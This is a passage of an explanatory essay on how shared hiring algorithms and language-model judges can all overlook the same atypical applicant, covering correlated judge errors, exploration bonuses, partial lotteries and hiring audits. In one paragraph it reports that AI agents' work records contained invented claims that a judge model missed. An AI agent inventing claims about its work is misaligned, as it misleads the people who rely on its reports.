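But "identify" here means only that someone who could see every group's records would know which arm was better. In the example, each group still has an 18% chance of giving up on cooks, so the average share of employers who refuse them is 18% in both cases. Separate groups help because they rarely all give up, so a cook can nearly always find an employer willing to hire her, and evidence about cooks keeps growing. The groups that gave up benefit only if somebody shares that evidence with them.

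### Exploring because the favorite is taken

In the bandit model, any number of players can pull the same arm, but two firms can't both hire the same person full-time. Firms that share a ranking therefore have to work their way down it and try people they would not have chosen first. Hedden and Raghavan ran another simulation to see whether this removes the problem.

The firms hired from a pool of 100 candidates over 200 rounds. In each round, they took turns hiring whichever available candidate looked best to them, and then everyone saw how every hire had performed. Before the first round, each firm saw five results for every candidate. Under monoculture, all firms saw the same five, while under polyculture, each firm saw its own five.

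Under polyculture, the firms still made better hires over the 200 rounds, and their combined records at the end misidentified fewer of the best candidates. But when the firms pooled all their initial results into one ensemble, they made much better hires than under polyculture, and their final records were about as good at identifying the best candidates.

The simulation assumes that firms see how their rivals' employees perform, which Hedden and Raghavan admit is unrealistic. It also gives candidates many chances to be hired, while a real applicant may have only a few. Firms that share a list have to move down it as candidates are hired, but this helps only applicants near enough to the top. If there are 50 jobs and the cook is 90th on every firm's list, no firm will reach her.

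### How serious is the problem in practice?

A shared algorithm could explore on purpose by adding a bonus to candidates' scores when its predictions about them are uncertain, a method that *Hiring as Exploration* tested on a firm's hiring data. Hedden and Raghavan worry that users might not accept this, because each would bear the burden of an experiment that mainly helps later users.

Even so, they doubt that a lack of exploration is usually severe. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already experiment with results that are not their best guesses, and users have not abandoned them. Research on bandits also shows that a little randomness, or some variety in what people want, can produce enough exploration without anyone planning it. A few people who like taking risks can have the same effect. Competition should help too, since a firm gains an advantage over its rivals by finding good people the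 shared algorithm overlooks.

These reasons are less reassuring for language models that read applications. Platforms can learn from experiments because the results affect later rankings. A language model's judgment of cooks stays the same however well other cooks perform, unless someone retrains it or gives it that information. Random variation between runs might occasionally get the cook an interview if the decision is close, but rarely if the model reliably ignores the best evidence in her favor. Competition works only if some firm suspects that the overlooked applicants are good.

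People who depart from the software's advice, as recruiters at Jobindex often did, may be a better source of exploration. They give overlooked applicants another chance, unless they overlook the same people themselves.

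## What would keep atypical candidates from being missed everywhere?

The ship's cook gets an interview if at least one employer notices the line about her forecasting system or interviews her without noticing it. Panels of models, human reviewers and better prompts are meant to get the line noticed. Exploration bonuses and lotteries work even if nobody notices it, so they could also help the jockey, whose file gave no sign of his talent. Most of these remedies also bring in more people like the magician with the purchased award.

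### How many judges is a panel worth?

An employer could ask several models instead of one. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n models are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's errors have variance σ², the average error of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between the judges' errors raises this to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and n_eff is the number of independent judges whose average error would have that same variance. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.39, any number of models is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

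Ten models whose errors correlate at 0.77, as in Spiro's forecasting data, would be about as informative as 1.26 independent judges (10 / 7.93). This is probably an underestimate, because Spiro's method of calculating errors inflated the correlation.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* applied the formula to panels that judged which of two answers was better. The table shows results for the same 400 pairs of answers.

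| Panel | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All 11 models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The 11 models were equivalent to far more independent judges than the first three, but their majority was right slightly less often because the open-weight models made more mistakes. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3%, against 68.0% for the first three. Mixing strong and weak models can therefore help, but an employer would have to check this on its own cases. The formula also doesn't give the chance that every model misses the cook, because that depends on more than the relationships between pairs of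 models.

Simpler ways to make a panel more independent have mostly failed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges after rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the possible answers or adding randomness. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 1.9. Weighting votes by each model's accuracy, or by its estimated pattern of errors, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes. Five models provided 90% of the independence of all nine, so an employer would gain little by paying for the other four.

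Panels can still correct mistakes that only one model makes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that a majority vote of three models found more rule-breaking posts than single models did, with fewer false alarms. Running one model three times is less promising. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a model checked records of AI agents' work, and voting over three runs tripled the cost with no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented claims. All three runs had missed 32 of them, and each of the other ten had been flagged by only one run.

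### When one model disagrees

Those ten cases suggest treating a lone dissent as a reason to look again. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which a panel of three models gave a one-sided verdict on a claim although the evidence conflicted. In 13 of them, one model had flagged the conflict but was outvoted. A person who reviewed every split decision could have caught those 13, but not the other 14, in which the models were unanimous.

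Some panels let a minority of models overrule the majority. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked whether other models' outputs were valid, and they tended to approve too many. The largest error for any of the six systems they checked was 14.8% under a simple majority and 2.8% when any four votes were enough to reject an output. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) compared four ways to combine models reviewing legal answers. The best let any single model mark a statement as wrong and otherwise followed the majority.

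These panels needed more rejections, but the cook needs a minority of models to be able to overturn a rejection. Suppose five models reject 1,000 applications, ten of which contain decisive evidence like hers. Six of those ten get a high score from at least one model, and 94 of the others get a stray high score. A recruiter who reads all 100 finds six excellent applicants. At five minutes each, that takes a little over eight hours, which is justified if an excellent hire is worth much more than a day of a recruiter's time. The recruiter still misses the other four because no model gave them a high score.

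Human review makes most sense when the dissenting model gives the same verdict on repeated runs and its explanation includes a fact missing from the others. The recruiter can then check that fact first, whereas averaging the models' scores would hide the disagreement.

Unanimous rejections need a different check. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) scores the risk that a panel is wrong based on how ambiguous the case is, how poorly the votes fit a statistical model of the judges, and how easily small changes to the input alter the verdict. On five benchmarks, the score helped find errors even when the panel largely agreed. But if every model confidently ignores the cook's line however the application is worded, her rejection may get a low risk score. A recruiter should therefore also read a random sample of unanimous rejections.

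### Better prompts and more varied training

Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for several answers with their probabilities makes its creative writing more varied, but more variety does not make its judgments better. Suppose a model answers "reject, 90%; interview, 10%" for every ship's cook who applies. The employer learns that some cooks would do well, but not which ones. The request improves judgment only if the decisive line in a cook's application raises the probability the model gives to "interview".

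An employer could also ask the model what in the file might make this applicant an exception. In *CounterCount*, a general warning raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 4.3 points. This request is more specific, so it may work better, but it could also lead the model to exaggerate the importance of the magician's award. Testing the request on matched triples would show whether it helps models tell real exceptions from details like that award.

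One change to prompts has improved judgment itself. In *RTLC* (2026), a model judges a case several times, then reads all its verdicts and reasons, compares their strengths and weaknesses, and writes a final verdict. It can side with a minority verdict if that verdict has the better argument. The final verdict differed from the majority on 24 test questions and was right on 18. This is a small sample, and the method needs at least one early verdict to contain the right argument, so it would not help if the model overlooked the cook's line every time.

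Developers could also train models on preferences from more varied people, such as recruiters who have successfully hired people with unusual careers. This might weaken typicality bias, but it would not undo any narrowing that comes from the examples a model imitates earlier in training. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested three small open-weight models, each with two prompts. After further training on preferences, their errors were slightly less correlated (0.15 instead of 0.17) and their accuracy was almost the same. The experiment didn't compare varied with uniform preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about whether more varied raters would help.

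### Several models from one dataset

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether developers can train several models on the same data without giving them the same blind spots. It studies programs that learn to answer yes or no from labeled examples. Each program must be accurate overall, and all k programs should rarely be wrong about the same person. If each program were trained on its own dataset and had a chance q of being wrong about that person, all k would be wrong with probability q^k.

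With a single dataset, how much it helps to train a model again depends on where its errors come from. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which a program sees the examples. Training again with new random choices gives a candidate another chance if the error came from those choices, but barely helps if it came from the data.

The main result covers learning methods that rarely depend on which dataset they happen to receive. Suppose that, with the random choices held fixed, switching to another dataset from the same population changes the answer about a person with probability at most ρ. Suppose also that q is below one half. Then, with probability at least 1 − √ρ, the dataset is one for which

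Pr(all k programs are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

For example, if q is 10% and ρ is 1%, five programs are all wrong about her at most 0.24% of the time (0.3^5), for at least 90% of possible datasets. A method this consistent across datasets still produces varied programs. If the data hardly affect the answer, most errors must come from the random choices, and each new program uses fresh ones.

Such methods need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues advise splitting a large dataset and training each program on a separate part, unless developers want that consistency for other reasons. For a fixed amount of data, each program may be less accurate, but the programs are less likely to all fail the same person.

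No method can make up for evidence that is missing from the data. Suppose one in 1,000 people is a former ship's cook qualified for the job. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of these cooks (0.999^1,000), and every program trained on it may reject them. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 people. Cohen and colleagues prove that some problems require this kind of increase in data, however many programs the developers train. In hiring, even a large dataset may not be enough, because it usually lacks outcomes for people employers rejected.

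Employers also risk all missing the same candidate if they build their programs on the same pretrained model. Suppose half of all possible pretrained models would make every program built on them miss the cook, and the other half would make none miss her. If ten employers build on one randomly chosen model, there is a 50% chance that all ten miss her. If each employer's model is instead chosen independently, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

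The theory is about simple yes-or-no programs, whereas a language model might recognize the cook's achievement without having seen a similar applicant. The theory is still a useful warning for companies that adapt the same base model and count the results as separate opinions.

### Giving credit for uncertainty

An employer can also interview people because it knows little about applicants like them. *Hiring as Exploration*, by the economists Li, Raymond and Bergman, tests a screening program that does this. The program predicts each applicant's chance of being hired after an interview and adds a bonus that is larger when the prediction is less certain.

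Suppose an ordinary graduate has a predicted chance of 30% and a bonus of 2 points, and the cook has a predicted chance of 15% and a bonus of 20 points. The cook scores 35 and the graduate 32, so the cook gets the interview. As the employer interviews more cooks, the bonus shrinks. If the cooks do well, their predicted chance rises and they keep getting interviews. If they do badly, the program stops choosing them.

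The researchers used 88,666 applications that a large American company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters had rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés. The researchers trained their programs, which were not language models, on applications from 2016 and 2017, then simulated the choices the programs would have made afterward. They compared the program with the bonus to an ordinary program that chose only by predicted chance.

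| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired after interview | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Program without the bonus | 32% | 4.2% |
| Program with the bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

The bonus reduced the share hired by five points compared with the ordinary program, but the share was still far above the recruiters'. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants, so the program with the bonus chose them more often than their share of applicants would predict. Even when the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from this program, it chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

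The hiring rates for the programs are estimates, because nobody knows how people without interviews would have done. The researchers inferred their chances from similar people who had been interviewed, which would be misleading if recruiters had spotted merit that the data did not record. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check for this by comparing applicants chosen by strict and lenient recruiters. Those chosen by strict recruiters did no better, which suggests that the recruiters were not spotting much hidden merit.

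The study is a simulation based on one company's records, not a live trial. It mostly measures candidates' quality by whether the company hired them, so if interviewers shared the résumé screeners' blind spots, the program would learn them too. The researchers had job performance data for only a few of the people hired.

The data included degrees and types of employer, but no line like the cook's. The bonus would help her only if the program classified her background as rare, and it would also help the jockey and the magician for the same reason. Interviewers would then have to tell them apart. An employer that screens with a language model could add a similar bonus, but it would need its own records to estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

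### Lotteries near the cutoff

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose leaving some decisions to chance. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that people with a claim to something scarce should have some chance of getting it, with better chances for those with stronger claims. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 49% chance, always choosing the first leaves the second with no chance of getting the kidney.

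A partial lottery randomizes only the less clear decisions. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants and 20 interview places. The ten highest-ranked applicants get interviews, and the next 20 enter a draw for the other ten places, with better odds for higher scores. Someone ranked 25th has roughly an even chance of an interview instead of none. If ten employers share the ranking but hold separate draws, her chance of being rejected by all ten is only about 0.1%. If they also share a single draw, they all make the same decision about her, so that chance is about 50%.

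In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, a quarter of people could receive a place. A partial lottery lowered the expected success rate of those chosen by about 2% but reduced systemic exclusion by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. They also used Swiss records from 2003 to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year, so those people could receive help. Selecting the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time. Replacing half of those selections with a lottery among people near the cutoff lowered that rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

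The main objection to a lottery is that it passes over better candidates. The applicant ranked 15th, once sure of an interview, may now lose it to someone ranked 25th. Hedden and Raghavan point out that job applicants do not have equal claims and that fairness may require choosing the most qualified. They add that Broome finds it plausible that weaker claims should get a chance but doesn't argue for it. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a lottery would be very unfair if it let someone with a trivial need beat someone whose life was at stake.

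The partial lottery largely answers Hooker's objection, because people with very strong or very weak claims do not enter the draw. Jain and colleagues answer the worry about merit by arguing that predictions near the cutoff are too uncertain to show who is better. This argument is convincing for applicants ranked 15th and 25th if their scores are nearly equal, but less so if the model's predictions reliably distinguish them.

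The cook may rank 90th, far outside the draw, if a model ignores her line. Jain and colleagues also tested a lottery for people with unusual records, who made up a fifth of the population. It redistributed among them only the places that they would have received anyway, about 2% of all places, so each person had only about a 2.5% chance. An employer that wanted to find people like the cook would have to set aside more interviews and accept that many would not lead to a hire.

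Lotteries are suitable only when people compete for something scarce. Jain and colleagues reject them for criminal trials, where each defendant deserves a judgment on the facts. The same reasoning applies to medical diagnosis, since diagnosing one patient correctly does not prevent another from being diagnosed correctly.

### What audits measure

Laws on hiring software mostly address discrimination against groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools that compares how often they favor people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law does not require a comparison by age. The EU's AI Act classifies software that screens job applicants as high-risk and sets requirements for its data, records, accuracy and human oversight. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected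 groups. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years.

None of these rules requires anyone to measure how often several employers reject the same person. Every tool on the market could therefore pass an audit even if all of them rejected the cook. Human oversight might help her, but only if the person in charge reads rejected applications and not just the software's decisions.

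Bommasani and colleagues show that a vendor can make part of this measurement. Pymetrics gave each applicant a unique ID that worked across employers, so the researchers could count who had failed everywhere. Under their agreement, the company could not edit or block the results. The researchers ask lawmakers to require more transparency and to give independent researchers more access. A law could go further and require large vendors to publish the share of repeat applicants whom their software never recommends. Counting rejections across different vendors would be harder because someone would have to link their records while protecting applicants' privacy.

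Hedden and Raghavan note that an auditor may find it easier to detect and correct discrimination when every decision comes from one ranking than when many tools interact. A single shared tool should also make a blind spot easier to detect and correct, provided the auditor looks for it.

To find out whether the tools overlook people like the cook, auditors would need to run the same matched triples through each widely used tool, with the settings employers use, and report how often all the tools miss the decisive line. Counting rejections would not be enough, because weak applicants also get rejected repeatedly.
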